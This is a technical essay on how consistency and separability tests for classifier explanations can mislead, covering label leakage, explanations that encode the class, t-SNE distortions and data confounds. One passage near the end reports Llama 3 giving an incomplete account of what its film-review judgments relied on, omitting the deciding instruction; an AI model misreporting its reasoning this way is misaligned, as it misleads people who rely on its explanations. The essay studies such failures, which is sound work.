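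*Composite Silhouette* (2026) notes that averaging over classes can put too much emphasis on small clusters, whose scores may be based on only a few points. Dembinsky and colleagues describe another summary, the worst case over inputs, which suits users who need every decision to have a reliable explanation. It depends entirely on one input, so a single mislabelled picture can determine it.

The silhouette score also favours compact, round clusters, but classes need not have that shape. A class with two distinct groups of explanations gets a low score even if no other class comes near either group. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found a similar mismatch in biology. Researchers developed the score for clusters found without labels, and its assumptions typically fail when biologists use it to check how well they have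 combined single-cell data sets.

### Predicting the class from the explanation

Another approach is to train a second classifier to predict the class from the explanation, instead of averaging distances. *Learning by Self-Explaining* does this with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. It also reports a distance ratio, which is the inverse of the one in the example, so lower values mean better separation. The paper compares ordinary models with models trained to give explanations that a second model can use to solve the same task.

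| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, trained | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 12.3% | 99.9% | 2.70 | 0.70 |
| ChestMNIST, normal and abnormal X-rays | 74.9% | 99.9% | 3.89 | 0.75 |
| CLEVR-Hans3, three kinds of scene | 93.5% | 100% | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| CUB-10, ten bird species | 100% | 100% | 0.0266 | 0.0024 |

The two models have the same accuracy on CUB-10, although their ratios differ elevenfold. Once a classifier makes no errors, moving the classes further apart can't improve its accuracy. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, a neuroscience study, ran into the same limit when a classifier identified fingers from brain activity with nearly 100% accuracy. The study added a continuous distance measure, which is arguably more sensitive.

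The 12.3% accuracy on MNIST is barely better than guessing, even though the ordinary network classified 98.7% of the digits correctly. The explanations might still contain information about the digit that a linear classifier misses but a more flexible one would find. Accuracies for different numbers of classes aren't comparable, since guessing gives 10% with ten equally common classes and 50% with two.

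*Learning by Self-Explaining* passes the explanations through a second network of the same design and compares the resulting features. This network was trained on the original classification task from a different random start. Its features already help distinguish the classes, so the ratio depends on its training as well as on the explanations.

A classifier can separate two classes even when the mean distance between them is barely larger than the mean distance within them. Suppose that channel 1 contributes 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, while 511 other channels vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and have the same mean for both classes. The average squared distance is 1,022 within a class and 1,026 between the classes, so the typical distances differ by only about 0.2%. A linear classifier that uses only channel 1 still tells cats from dogs without error.

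A linear rule that classifies an explanation as a fox when its two contributions add up to more than 1.2 identifies both foxes and rejects all the cats and dogs, even though the foxes' silhouette score is −0.71. High accuracy is therefore evidence of separability but not of consistency. Classes can also differ in ways that a linear rule handles poorly. *Relational representations in classification* distinguishes differences in location from differences in dispersion (how spread out each class is) and in dimensionality.

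Accuracy has to be measured on held-out explanations, as in *Learning by Self-Explaining*. Otherwise, with 512 channels and fewer than 512 pictures, a linear model can usually fit any assignment of labels, even a random one.

Accuracy also needs a better baseline than guessing, because an explanation can carry over information from the input. On MNIST and ChestMNIST, the explanations in *Learning by Self-Explaining* are the pixel values multiplied by their gradients, so they contain traces of the picture. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) uses a stricter baseline. Its method explains a layer by turning the layer's activations back into a picture. Schneider and Vlachos train one classifier on these pictures and an identical one on pictures from an autoencoder, a network that learns only to compress and reproduce its input, and report the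 difference in accuracy.

For most layers, the pictures made from the classifier's activations gave better accuracy than the autoencoder's, though they resembled the originals less. For example, the second-to-last layer of a ResNet gave 60% on CIFAR-100, compared with 53% for the autoencoder. The last layer gave only 39%, compared with 51%. That layer is closest to the decision, so this kind of accuracy is a doubtful measure of how well an explanation represents the decision.

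### Separability by the size and shape of cell nuclei

Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, measure separability in terms that pathologists use. Their network classifies images of breast tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. It treats each image as a graph whose nodes are cell nuclei, and an explanation gives every nucleus an importance score. For two classes, the calculation runs as follows:

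1. Select the $k$ most important nuclei in each image.
2. Measure an attribute of these nuclei, such as their area, and pool the values of each class into a histogram.
3. Compute the Wasserstein distance between the two histograms.
4. Average the distances over the attributes of one concept, such as the four that describe a nucleus's shape.
5. Repeat for $k$ = 5, 10, and so on up to 50, and take the area under the resulting curve.

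This gives one score for each concept and pair of classes. There are five concepts: size, shape, shape variation, density and chromaticity. Jaume and colleagues then take the maximum over the concepts, their average, and the correlation between the concepts' scores and their importance according to three pathologists. Summed over the three pairs of classes, the results were:

| Method | Maximum | Average | Correlation with pathologists |
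|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 12.98 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| GraphGrad-CAM++ | 9.09 | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | 9.01 | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| GraphLRP | 6.07 | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.39 | 3.00 | −0.86 |

GNNExplainer, which searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction, has the highest maximum and average but only the third-highest correlation. Its large lead on the maximum comes from a single concept, the size of the nuclei, which gives the highest score for every pair of classes. Its average is only slightly higher than those of the two Grad-CAM methods.

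The random selection is the most useful row for interpreting the others. It uses no information about the network, yet its average score of 3.00 is nearly half the best result. Some of this score probably reflects real differences between the tissues, which any sample of nuclei would show, and some arises because two finite samples almost never have identical histograms. GraphLRP's average is 1.44 above that of random nuclei and GNNExplainer's is 3.25 above it, so the relative gap between the two methods is larger than in the raw scores.

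These scores test separability but not consistency, because the histograms pool nuclei from all the images of a class and so can't show whether the explanations of individual images are alike. If half the malignant images had explanations with only large nuclei and half with only small ones, the pooled histogram would be the same as if every explanation had both.

### Which inputs to include

Leaving out misclassified inputs can raise consistency considerably. Suppose 90% of a class's pictures are correctly classified and have a mean cosine of 0.95 with each other. The other 10% have a mean cosine of 0.3 with the correct ones and 0.5 among themselves. Consistency is 0.95 for the correct pictures alone but 0.83 for all of them, because nearly a fifth of the pairs match a correctly classified picture with a misclassified one. Xie and colleagues included only correctly classified inputs, so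 their similarities describe the network only when it classifies correctly.

In Deng and colleagues' plots, correctly classified test inputs clustered tightly around their class average, while misclassified ones tended to lie near or beyond the boundary with another class. Under the argument for the tests, a good explanation should produce this pattern, so counting misclassified inputs as failures of consistency would penalize the explanation for the network's mistakes.

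Grouping by predicted class avoids this penalty, but if the network is accurate, for example on 99% of inputs, the groups are almost the same as when grouping by true class. Only the misclassified inputs can show whether explanations follow the prediction or the true label. One can compute how often the explanation of a misclassified input is closer to the average explanation for the predicted class than to that for the true class. All the explanations in this comparison have to follow the same rule for choosing the target class.

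A network may have adjusted to individual training pictures, so consistency on them shows only that its logic is stable for familiar cases. A claim about how the network will treat new pictures needs to be tested on held-out ones. If the score uses a class average, that average should exclude the picture being compared, because in a small class the picture would noticeably shift the average towards itself.

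### Resampling and shuffled labels

A hundred pictures form 4,950 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each picture appears in 99 of them. One unusual picture lowers 99 cosines, so an error margin that treats the pairs as independent will be much too narrow.

The bootstrap avoids this by resampling pictures instead of pairs. It draws 100 pictures from the class at random with replacement, recomputes the whole score, including any class averages, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. Pairs in which a picture is matched with its own copy have a cosine of 1 and need to be left out. They make up about 1% of pairs in a class of 100 but 10% in a class of ten. When two kinds of explanation are compared, both scores should be computed from the same resampled pictures, so that the bootstrap measures the uncertainty of the difference.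 The bootstrap does not measure the variation between networks, which requires training several.

A permutation test checks whether a score could have arisen if the explanations were unrelated to the classes. It shuffles the class labels among the explanations, recomputes the score, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as good as the real one. If this happens in $r$ of $N$ shuffles, the p-value is $(r+1)/(N+1)$. Neuroscientists use similar tests on distances between patterns of brain activity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* offers one that shuffles the labels of the stimuli, and *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* uses 1,000 shuffles to express a score as a number of standard deviations from its chance level.

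For the six explanations in the example, there are only 15 ways to divide the pictures into three pairs. The real division has the highest mean within-class cosine of the 15, but its p-value is still 1/15, or about 0.07. Six pictures can't give a significant result at the usual 0.05 level, however well the classes separate.

With thousands of pictures, almost any representation related to the class will pass the test, including activation patterns and probably raw pixels, because even a weak relation can give a tiny p-value. The test also doesn't correct confusability for the number of classes. Shuffled classes all have nearly the same average, so the cosines between their averages are close to 1, and the real classes easily get a better score. The test is also uninformative if the true label was used to produce the explanations, because shuffling the labels afterwards doesn't remove its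 influence.

### What a t-SNE plot leaves out

Papers often support these scores with a t-SNE plot, which arranges the explanations on a plane so that close neighbours stay together. Deng and colleagues show one in which the decision patterns of CIFAR-10 form tidy clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that data with any silhouette score between 0 and 1 can produce the same perfectly clustered plot, so the plot can't show how strongly the original data cluster.

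The reason lies in how t-SNE measures closeness. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood, the closeness of $j$ to $i$ is

$$\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Multiplying all the distances by a constant also has no effect, because $\sigma_i$ adjusts to the scale of the data.

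This is a particular problem for the class tests. For unit vectors, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. Suppose all pairs within a class have the same cosine, and all pairs from different classes share a lower one. The plots are then the same whether these cosines are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.12 and 0.10, although the explanations are highly consistent in the first case and hardly consistent in the second. Independent noise in hundreds of channels has much the same effect, because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance.

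Small changes in the data can also alter the plot completely. When Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1%, they got strikingly different plots. It is therefore risky to infer much from two points lying close together, as *SIC* (2025) does. This paper, which presents an interpretable image classifier, finds two of the model's reference examples from different classes side by side in a t-SNE plot and attributes this to a weak internal representation. The distance between the original vectors would be better evidence.

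Deng and colleagues also plot the first two principal components, the directions in which the explanations vary most. Projecting onto these directions never increases the distance between two points, so any gap between classes in the plot also exists in the original data. But the plot omits variation in every other direction, so a class can look compact even when its explanations are widely scattered.

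## When the explanation already contains the label

The first section described a made-up rule that passes both class tests by crediting every cat's score to one channel and every dog's to another. If the rule picks the channel by predicted class, its explanations only repeat the prediction. When they are grouped by predicted class, even the silhouette score is perfect, and a second classifier recovers the class every time. Grouping them by true class hardly exposes this, because a network that correctly classifies 99% of each class's pictures would still get a consistency of about 0.98.

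This is an extreme case of circular validation, which is a test whose favourable result was built into the thing tested or into the way it was chosen. Researchers in other sciences call the problem circular analysis or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data first to define the variables and then to test them. In its example, some neurons show no overall response to an experiment, so the researchers split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons now seem to have become more active. Random fluctuation alone would produce this result, because a neuron that is unusually quiet at the first measurement will usually be less quiet at the second.

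No one would publish such a rule, but the class can enter an explanation in less obvious ways.

### How the label enters a decision pattern

For ResNet and GoogLeNet, a channel's gradient weight is its learned weight divided by the constant $Z$. Write $w_c$ for the vector of class $c$'s learned weights, $F(x)$ for the pooled activations of picture $x$, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. The decision pattern is then

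$$p^c(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, w_c \odot F(x).$$

Deng and colleagues use the true class as the target class. They multiply every cat's activations by the cat weights and every dog's by the dog weights, so the explanations already contain the label when the tests compare them.

An extreme example is an artificial network with four channels whose pooled activations are (1, 1, 1, 1) for every picture. The weights are (3, 1, 0, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0, 1, 3) for "dog". Both scores are always 4, so the network can't distinguish cats from dogs.

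| Representation | Consistency | Confusability |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | 1 | 1 |
| Decision pattern for the true class | 1 | 0 |

Apart from the constant, every cat has the decision pattern (3, 1, 0, 0) and every dog has (0, 0, 1, 3). Decision patterns therefore get perfect scores on both tests, even though the network has learned nothing about the difference between the classes. The activation patterns correctly show that the network treats all pictures alike.

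Xie and colleagues' neuron paths can have the same problem, because they start from the predicted class. If the artificial network breaks its ties at random, a path with $\alpha = 0.7$ contains only channel 1 when the prediction is "cat" and only channel 4 when it is "dog". Paths are therefore identical for the same prediction and share no channels for different ones. In a deeper network the effect could carry over to earlier layers, because their relevance comes from the channels that the class weights favour.

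This inference from the published formulas doesn't show that any published result is wrong. The networks that Deng and colleagues tested classify pictures, so their activations must differ between classes. The derivation is exact only for a linear output layer. In VGG16, the gradient weights vary from picture to picture, so pictures of one class have similar weights at most.

### How much the weights could contribute

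A simple control would show how a label can increase separability without adding any information about the decision. An evaluator would draw a random plus or minus sign for each channel in each class, then multiply every activation pattern by the signs for its true class. The signs cancel in every product between two patterns from the same class, so consistency stays exactly the same. When the patterns come from different classes, about half the products become negative, and the cosine falls towards zero.

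For 64 channels of similar strength, the cosine between two class averages would typically be within about 0.125 of zero, and the cosine with the closest of nine other classes would be about 0.19. Meaningless signs could therefore account for most of the decision patterns' advantage in the small ResNet on CIFAR-10 (0.109 against 0.542), though probably not all of it. Activations are usually uneven, and a few strong channels would make the control's result vary more.

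Unlike random signs, class weights can raise consistency if they are concentrated on a few channels. For example, two pictures with pooled activations (2, 1, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 3, 0) have a cosine of 0.24. Multiplying the activations by the cat weights (3, 1, 0, 0) gives (6, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0, 0), which have a cosine of 0.99. If a single channel had all the weight, any two pictures that activated it would have a cosine of 1.

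The comparison between decision patterns and activation patterns is uneven because only the decision patterns use the label. If decision patterns score better, it could be because the network's use of its channels is more orderly than its activations, or merely because the decision patterns already contain information about the label.

### Are the weights part of the decision?

One can reply that the weights belong in the explanation. The network multiplies its activations by them, so if two cat images differ only in channels with zero weight for "cat", the network reached their cat scores in the same way.

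This is a good reason to include the weights in an explanation, but it doesn't make the test results informative, because anyone can read the weights from the network without showing it a picture. In the artificial network, the cosine between (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) is 0 whatever pictures the network is run on. The test shows only that the two classes have different weights, which is true of almost any network with a linear output layer.

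Neuroscience has a similar problem. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) estimates that circular reasoning that presents existing knowledge as new discovery affected more than three thousand studies over a decade. Rubinov recommends putting what is already known into a benchmark model and testing the proposed discovery against it.

For decision patterns, the benchmark could be the average activations of all pictures multiplied by each class's weights. In the running example of two cats and two dogs, the average activations are (1.625, 1, 1.5), and the weights are (2, 1, 0) for "cat" and (0.5, 1, 2) for "dog". Multiplying the same average by each set of weights gives (3.25, 1, 0) for "cat" and (0.81, 1, 3) for "dog", with a cosine of 0.33. The weights alone thus produce much of the apparent improvement from 0.67 for activation patterns to 0.14 for decision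 patterns, and only the drop from 0.33 to 0.14 depends on differences between the pictures.

### Removing the label from the target

The most direct fix is to explain the same class's score for every input. If that class is "cat", every picture in the artificial network has the pattern (3, 1, 0, 0). Consistency is still 1, but confusability rises from 0 to 1, which correctly shows that the network doesn't distinguish the classes.

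Another repair is to record the contributions to all classes at once, by joining the decision patterns for every class into one long vector. In the artificial network this vector is (3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3) for every picture, so confusability is again 1. For the two cats and two dogs, the results are:

| Target class | Consistency, cats | Consistency, dogs | Confusability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
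| "Cat" for every picture | 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| "Dog" for every picture | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Both classes at once | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| None (activation pattern) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The decision patterns lose their large lead once the target no longer depends on the label. These four pictures are invented, so the sizes of the changes are not evidence about real networks, but the example shows why the published comparison needs these extra rows.

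Fixing the target can hide a difference between classes. With "cat" as the target, Dog B and Cat A have the same pattern, (4, 1, 0), although the network gives Dog B a dog score of 7 and a cat score of 5. They differ in channel 3, but that channel has zero weight for "cat", so the difference doesn't appear in the pattern. Evaluators should use each class in turn as the fixed target and report when a separation appears for only some targets.

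Joining all classes avoids that choice. With a linear output layer, the cosine between two joined vectors is

$$\frac{\sum_k s_k^2\, F_k(x)\, F_k(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2\, F_k(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2\, F_k(x')^2}}, \qquad s_k^2 = \sum_c w_{ck}^2,$$

where $w_{ck}$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. This is the cosine between two activation patterns after each channel has been multiplied by the overall size of its weights, $s_k$. The joined vector therefore keeps the main advantage of contributions over raw activations, which is that they don't depend on a channel's arbitrary scale.

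Shuffling the target labels measures the label's influence but does not remove it. Each picture gets a random target class. One then computes its explanation for that target and groups the pictures by target. In the artificial network, the scores are 1 and 0 both before and after shuffling, so the target alone produces the whole result. For the four pictures, suppose Cat A and Dog B get the target "cat" while Cat B and Dog A get "dog". The consistencies are then 1 and 0.85 and the confusability is 0.33, so even these mixed groups look well separated.

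An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the labels only after the explanations are computed, would not detect that the explanations already contain the label. In the artificial network, shuffling would lower consistency to about 0.5, so the original score of 1 would look highly significant.

### The predicted class as the target

An explanation that targets the predicted class no longer needs the true label. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) examine what this achieves for methods that score input features. They call a method class-dependent if it gives different scores for different target classes. Their examples include LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, which provides the weights for the decision pattern.

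A class-dependent explanation for the true class can provably predict that class better than the complete input does, by leaving out evidence for other classes. For example, a hospital discharge note might contain the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation drops the word "denies", a patient whose chance of readmission is 55% might appear to have an 80% chance.

They looked for this effect in heart recordings, retinal images and discharge notes. For each method, they kept only the highest-scoring features and gave them to a model trained to predict the class from random subsets of features. On all three data sets, the model predicted the class better from the features selected by many class-dependent methods than from all the features. Errors in the model could also cause this. But with methods that provably can't leak the label, the improvement over the full-input result was smaller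 on average, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

An explanation for the predicted class can't leak the true label on average, because it depends only on the input. But Jethani and colleagues prove that it can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. Explaining the predicted class therefore only partly fixes the class tests. The explanation still uses that class's weights, so grouping by predicted class remains circular. Grouping by true class is little better when the network is accurate, because the two classes usually match.

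In the same paper, Jethani and colleagues defend a fixed target class for questions about one outcome, such as which parts of a molecule stop bacteria from growing. When the target varies between inputs, they advise looking at the explanations for all classes, though they doubt that people can manage so many. Their alternative is to produce a single explanation that preserves the probabilities of all classes. It values a set of features $s$ at

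$$v_x(s) = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y \mid x) \,\|\, P(y \mid x_s)\big),$$

where $x_s$ contains only the features in $s$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the class probabilities given those features are from the probabilities given the whole input. Evidence against the predicted class then counts as well as evidence for it.

In the experiments, methods of this type got the best scores on the heart recordings and retinal images, but LIME and a variant of SHAP did best on the discharge notes. On the heart recordings, Grad-CAM for the predicted class scored −0.069, almost the same as the best score of −0.068. The theoretical advantage therefore did not reliably produce better results in practice.

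### Explanations that encode the prediction

An explanation can reveal the class even if no one supplies the label, because a method that sees the whole input can work out the class and encode it in the features it selects. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found this in methods that train two networks together. A selector chooses the important features of each input, and a predictor predicts the class from those features alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate predictions from few features.

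One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. A single pixel's value contains far too little information for this. The selector had learned to recognise the digit and choose a pixel whose position encoded it, and the predictor had learned to decode the digit from that position. Jethani and colleagues prove that, without noise and with at least as many features as classes, the best solution for such a pair never needs more than one feature.

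A check called EVAL-X trains the predictor separately from the selector, on random selections of features. The predictor therefore learns how pixel values relate to the digit and cannot learn the selector's code.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

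L2X's accuracy drops almost to the level of guessing. REAL-X, the method the paper proposes, trains its selector with a predictor trained on random selections, and its accuracy drops much less. On chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses, L2X dropped from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists compared the four methods' explanations for 50 of the X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

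This is a serious problem for tests that measure separability by training a classifier on explanations. Like L2X's own predictor, such a classifier can learn whatever code the explanations contain. Testing it on held-out explanations doesn't help, because the code works for new inputs too.

EVAL-X could be adapted to channel explanations. One would train a classifier to predict the class from the activations of randomly chosen channels, then give it only the activations of the channels that each explanation ranks highest, without the explanation's weights. In the artificial network all activations are 1, so this classifier would do no better than chance.

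*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the problem in general terms. Its opening example is a method that explains diagnoses of pneumonia or a cold. The method looks at all of a patient's data, then highlights height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but the reader can tell the diagnosis from which one is highlighted. These explanations would also get perfect scores on the consistency and separability tests if the tests compared the sets of highlighted features.

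Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that is 1 if the method selects exactly this set. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur in practice,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a).$$

An explanation encodes the label when the method's choice of features gives information about the class $y$ beyond what the features' values give. A method that always selects the same features can't encode, because its choice carries no information. Using a fixed target class has a similar effect, because a constant target carries no information about an input's class.

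Encoding can be hard to notice. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, two showing colours and two showing animals, in which the colours determine which animal decides the label. An explanation that shows only the deciding animal looks reasonable, but it leaves out the colour that made that animal matter. They prove that ROAR, a common test that removes the highlighted features and retrains the model, can give such an explanation the best possible score. EVAL-X gives its highest score only to explanations that don't encode, but below that score it can rank an explanation that encodes above one that doesn't.

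Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha \cdot \text{average of } I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a).$$

The last term is the information that the selection adds about the class, and $\alpha$ (here not the width of neuron paths) sets the size of the penalty. In the patch experiment, EVAL-X gave −0.41 to the encoding explanation, which hid the colour, and −0.61 to one that always showed the same patch. STRIPE-X left the fixed explanation at −0.61 and lowered the encoding one to −0.87, below the −0.69 for guessing between two equally common classes.

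REAL-X failed this stricter check. When it was limited to a single patch, its explanations matched the encoding explanation on the entire data set. REAL-X was designed to prevent one form of encoding but produced another, which suggests that a separately trained predictor isn't enough to prevent encoding when the explanation must be very short.

Language models can also encode the label in their explanations. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list every word it had based its choice on. Each review contained one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The model's STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

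In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) derive the conditions under which a selection leaks nothing, show that existing methods don't meet them, and present a method, SUWR, that provably does. These guarantees apply to selected input features. For decision patterns, where the user supplies the target class directly, a fixed target is a simpler solution.

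### Training explanations to pass

Researchers can also train a network so that its explanations pass the tests. *Learning by Self-Explaining* does this by pairing the classifier with a second network, the critic. For images of digits and chest X-rays, training works as follows:

1. The classifier learns to classify images in the usual way.
2. For each image, the method multiplies every pixel by the gradient of the true class's score with respect to that pixel. The result is the explanation.
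3. The critic learns to predict the true class from these explanations.
4. The classifier then trains on a combined loss, $L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{critic}}$, where the second term is the critic's error on the explanations. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

The paper sets $\lambda$ to 100 or more so that the classifier doesn't focus mainly on good predictions. The linear model that measures separability has nearly the same task as the critic, so the rise in its accuracy from 12.3% to 99.9% on handwritten digits shows that the training achieved its aim. The rise is weak evidence that the explanations describe the decision better, because the classifier could reduce the critic's error by giving each class's gradients a recognisable shape, even if its predictions didn't depend on that shape.

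The true label also determines which score the explanation describes, both in training and in the test. This alone doesn't guarantee separation, since the ordinary network's explanations also used the true label and the linear model did barely better than guessing on them. But it gives the critic's training a signal that is easy to strengthen.

In experiments with images of geometric objects and birds, the critic's procedure resembles the class tests even more closely. For each class, the critic estimates how well each of a set of candidate rules, such as "contains a green cube", fits the images of that class and those of all other classes. It selects the rule with the largest difference between the two, and the classifier then learns to give explanations that match this rule for every image of the class. Because the selection favors separability and the shared rule enforces consistency,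 distances within classes shrink relative to distances between them, as expected.

*Learning by Self-Explaining* argues that the combined loss prevents explanations that look useful but that the classifier doesn't use. That seems too strong, because the classifier can satisfy the two parts of the loss by different means. Results that the critic didn't directly reward are better evidence. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.4% on the full chest X-ray data but fell from 98.7% to 98.0% on the full set of digits. Results on masking tests also improved, which suggests that the highlighted pixels mattered more to the trained networks.

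The approach failed on digits whose colour matched their class in training but was random in the test. The explanations mark which pixels matter but can't show whether a pixel matters for its colour or its position. Even when the critic used a separate set in which colour and class were unrelated, accuracy was only 46.0%, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary network trained on the same images. A classifier's explanations can therefore score well with a critic even when the classifier is much less accurate.

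### Tuning on the score

Selecting an explanation method by its consistency or separability has the same effect, but milder. Suppose a researcher tries 20 combinations of layer, threshold and distance, whose scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best score will be about 0.056 above the average, so reporting only that score makes an ordinary method look good.

Selecting individual channels by how well they separate the classes is much more dangerous. With 512 channels of pure noise and ten pictures each of cats and dogs, the class averages will differ by about 1.2 standard deviations in each of the ten channels where they differ most. A rule that adds up these channels with suitable signs would sort about 97% of the same pictures correctly but do no better than guessing on new ones.

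*Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* discusses this temptation in brain research, where large data sets allow many different analyses. It cites an early study that stated, "Time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves". Such openness is unusual, because researchers often alternate between looking at plots and running tests for months and lose track of which came first. Explanation research involves at least as many choices, and a pleasing t-SNE plot can easily influence them.

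Choosing the settings on one set of inputs and reporting the scores on another solves the problem for tuning, because chance patterns in the first set won't recur in the second. It doesn't help when the label is part of the target class or when training rewarded separability, because new explanations will be separable for the same reason as the old ones.

### Correlating a pattern with the loss

A result outside the class tests can also seem to confirm an explanation when both depend on the same numbers. Deng and colleagues found that the shift in a picture's decision pattern correlates strongly with the generalization gap. The gap is the picture's loss minus a constant for its class, and for true class $c$ the loss is

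$$-\log P_c = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{\,g_j - g_c}\Big).$$

The class score $g_c$ is the sum of the decision pattern's entries, apart from constants. The same activations, weights and true label therefore determine both the shift and the loss.

We can see how this produces a correlation by replacing Cat A's activations step by step with Dog A's while keeping the true label "cat". Cat A's own pattern serves as the class average.

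| Share of Dog A | Contributions to "cat" | Cat score | Dog score | Pattern shift | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (4, 1, 0) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 25% | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 3.5 | 0.003 | 0.47 |
| 50% | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.02 | 1.31 |
| 75% | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 4.5 | 0.14 | 2.58 |
| 100% | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 5 | 0.76 | 4.02 |

The correlation between shift and loss is 0.90, although the table describes only a picture that becomes less like a cat. As channel 1 fades, the cat score falls and the pattern turns away from the average. The shift in the activation pattern correlates with the loss even more strongly, at over 0.99, so a high correlation doesn't require the class weights. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that both kinds of shift correlate similarly with the gap.

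The correlation isn't mathematically guaranteed, so it was worth measuring. But Deng and colleagues give an algebraic derivation as the reason to expect a linear relation. The better that derivation explains the correlation, the less evidence the correlation provides about whether decision patterns capture the network's decision logic.

The loss is also an exact function of the class scores, so once the scores are known, the shift can't add any information about the loss. A more independent test would use an outcome that the scores don't determine, such as whether the prediction changes when someone crops or darkens the picture. If the shift predicted such changes better than the gap between the two highest scores does, it would contain information that the scores don't.

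## Class structure that comes from the data or the training

An explanation that doesn't contain the class label can pass both the consistency and separability tests for reasons unrelated to its quality. Photographs of cats resemble each other before any network processes them, and long training pushes a network's last layer toward representing all training pictures of a class similarly. A researcher has to measure both effects before crediting a good score to the explanation.

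### Pictures that already look alike

Suppose a function $E$ turns pictures into explanation representations and never magnifies a difference by more than a factor $L$:

$$\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Pictures that are close together then have explanations that are close together, whatever $E$ computes. If pictures of one class are closer to each other than to pictures of other classes, even a useless $E$, such as one that only blurs the picture, will tend to give explanations that are more similar within classes than between them.

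Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, ran 20 CIFAR-10 pictures through the first layer of pairs of ResNets and measured how closely the similarities between pictures in one network matched those in the other. Two networks with random noise added to every weight matched almost perfectly, at 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 matched slightly less well, at 0.95. The noisy networks matched because both largely preserved the similarities between the pictures themselves.

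Their correction subtracts the part of each similarity that the pixels predict. If $k_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ inside the network and $k^0_{ij}$ their similarity in pixels, the corrected value is

$$k_{ij} - \alpha\, k^0_{ij}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} k^0_{ij}\, k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (k^0_{ij})^2}.$$

After the correction, agreement was 0.43 for the noisy networks and 0.72 for the trained ones. The same subtraction works for the class tests, with $k_{ij}$ as the similarity of two explanations, but it helps mainly in early layers. Cui and colleagues tried to tell 50 pairs of trained networks from random pairs. With the corrected score, they identified all 50 in each of the first four blocks of layers and almost none in the last four. With the uncorrected score, they identified at most 28% in the fourth block.

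Matching is a simpler control. The evaluator pairs pictures from different classes that are as similar in pixels as two pictures of one class, such as a cat and a dog on the same sofa. In this invented example, the explanations depend only on how alike the pictures look:

| Pairs of pictures | Similarity of explanations, look-alike pairs | Similarity of explanations, other pairs | Share of look-alike pairs | Average |
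|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 0.9 | 0.4 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Different classes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.50 |

The averages suggest good separation, but among pairs that look equally alike, the class makes no difference.

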